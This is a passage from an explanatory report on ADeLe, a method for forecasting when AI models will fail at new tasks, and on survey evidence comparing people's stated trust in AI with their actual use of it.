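These are discrimination scores, so a forecast based only on a model's average accuracy would score 0.5. ADeLe did no better than its rival on familiar tasks, but its advantage grew as questions became less familiar. Its forecasts stayed well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an average error of about four percentage points. A company could therefore estimate how often a model would fail at a new kind of work, even if it could not identify every failure.

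The method's accuracy fell most for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection had too few questions hard enough for such models to fail. That is a concern for using the method on frontier models, which are much more capable than o1. The collection also consisted of written questions, with little of the interaction that makes agents difficult to predict.

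*Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. Microsoft took part in the research, and its summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts whether models including GPT-4o will succeed with about 88% accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 version correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. The method clearly adds information, but about one forecast in eight is still wrong.

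A company could build such forecasts into its product. The software would assess each question before the model answered, and send it to a stronger model or a person if the first model seemed likely to fail. Users would need to know much less about the model's weaknesses, but they would still depend on the company to act on a forecast of failure, which might mean turning away a paying customer.

### Stated trust and actual use

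Many people use AI without saying they trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. According to the summary in *Plural Voice Attribution* (2026), a set of research notes, the survey collected responses from more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly.

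Newer figures suggest that AI use is growing. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. Georgia CEO's *EY Survey* (2026) reports that 84% had used AI in the previous six months, and 16% used systems that act without human intervention. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults using AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it for these activities fell from 51% to 38%.

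Stated trust is a poor measure of trustworthiness because it depends on what people think the question is about. In the Melbourne survey, 54% were unwilling to trust AI systems, but 58% considered the technology untrustworthy (BusinessWorld, *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*). Some respondents may have been thinking about regulation, since only 43% thought their country's AI laws were sufficient (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). The polling firm Morning Consult asks whether people trust an AI brand to "do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). That is a reasonable question about a company, but it encourages people to judge a service as they would a friend, and it doesn't cover how often the product works.

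Trust also varies between countries. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Many people in both groups use the same few chatbots, which often work less well in languages with little training text, so the gap in trust is unlikely to come mainly from differences in reliability.

Use is no better as a measure, since people may use a chatbot and still check everything it writes. They also use AI out of convenience more than they realise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

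A better survey would give people a mixture of right and wrong answers from an AI system and record which ones they relied on. If they relied on the wrong answers about as often as the right ones, their trust, whether high or low, would not reflect the system's reliability.
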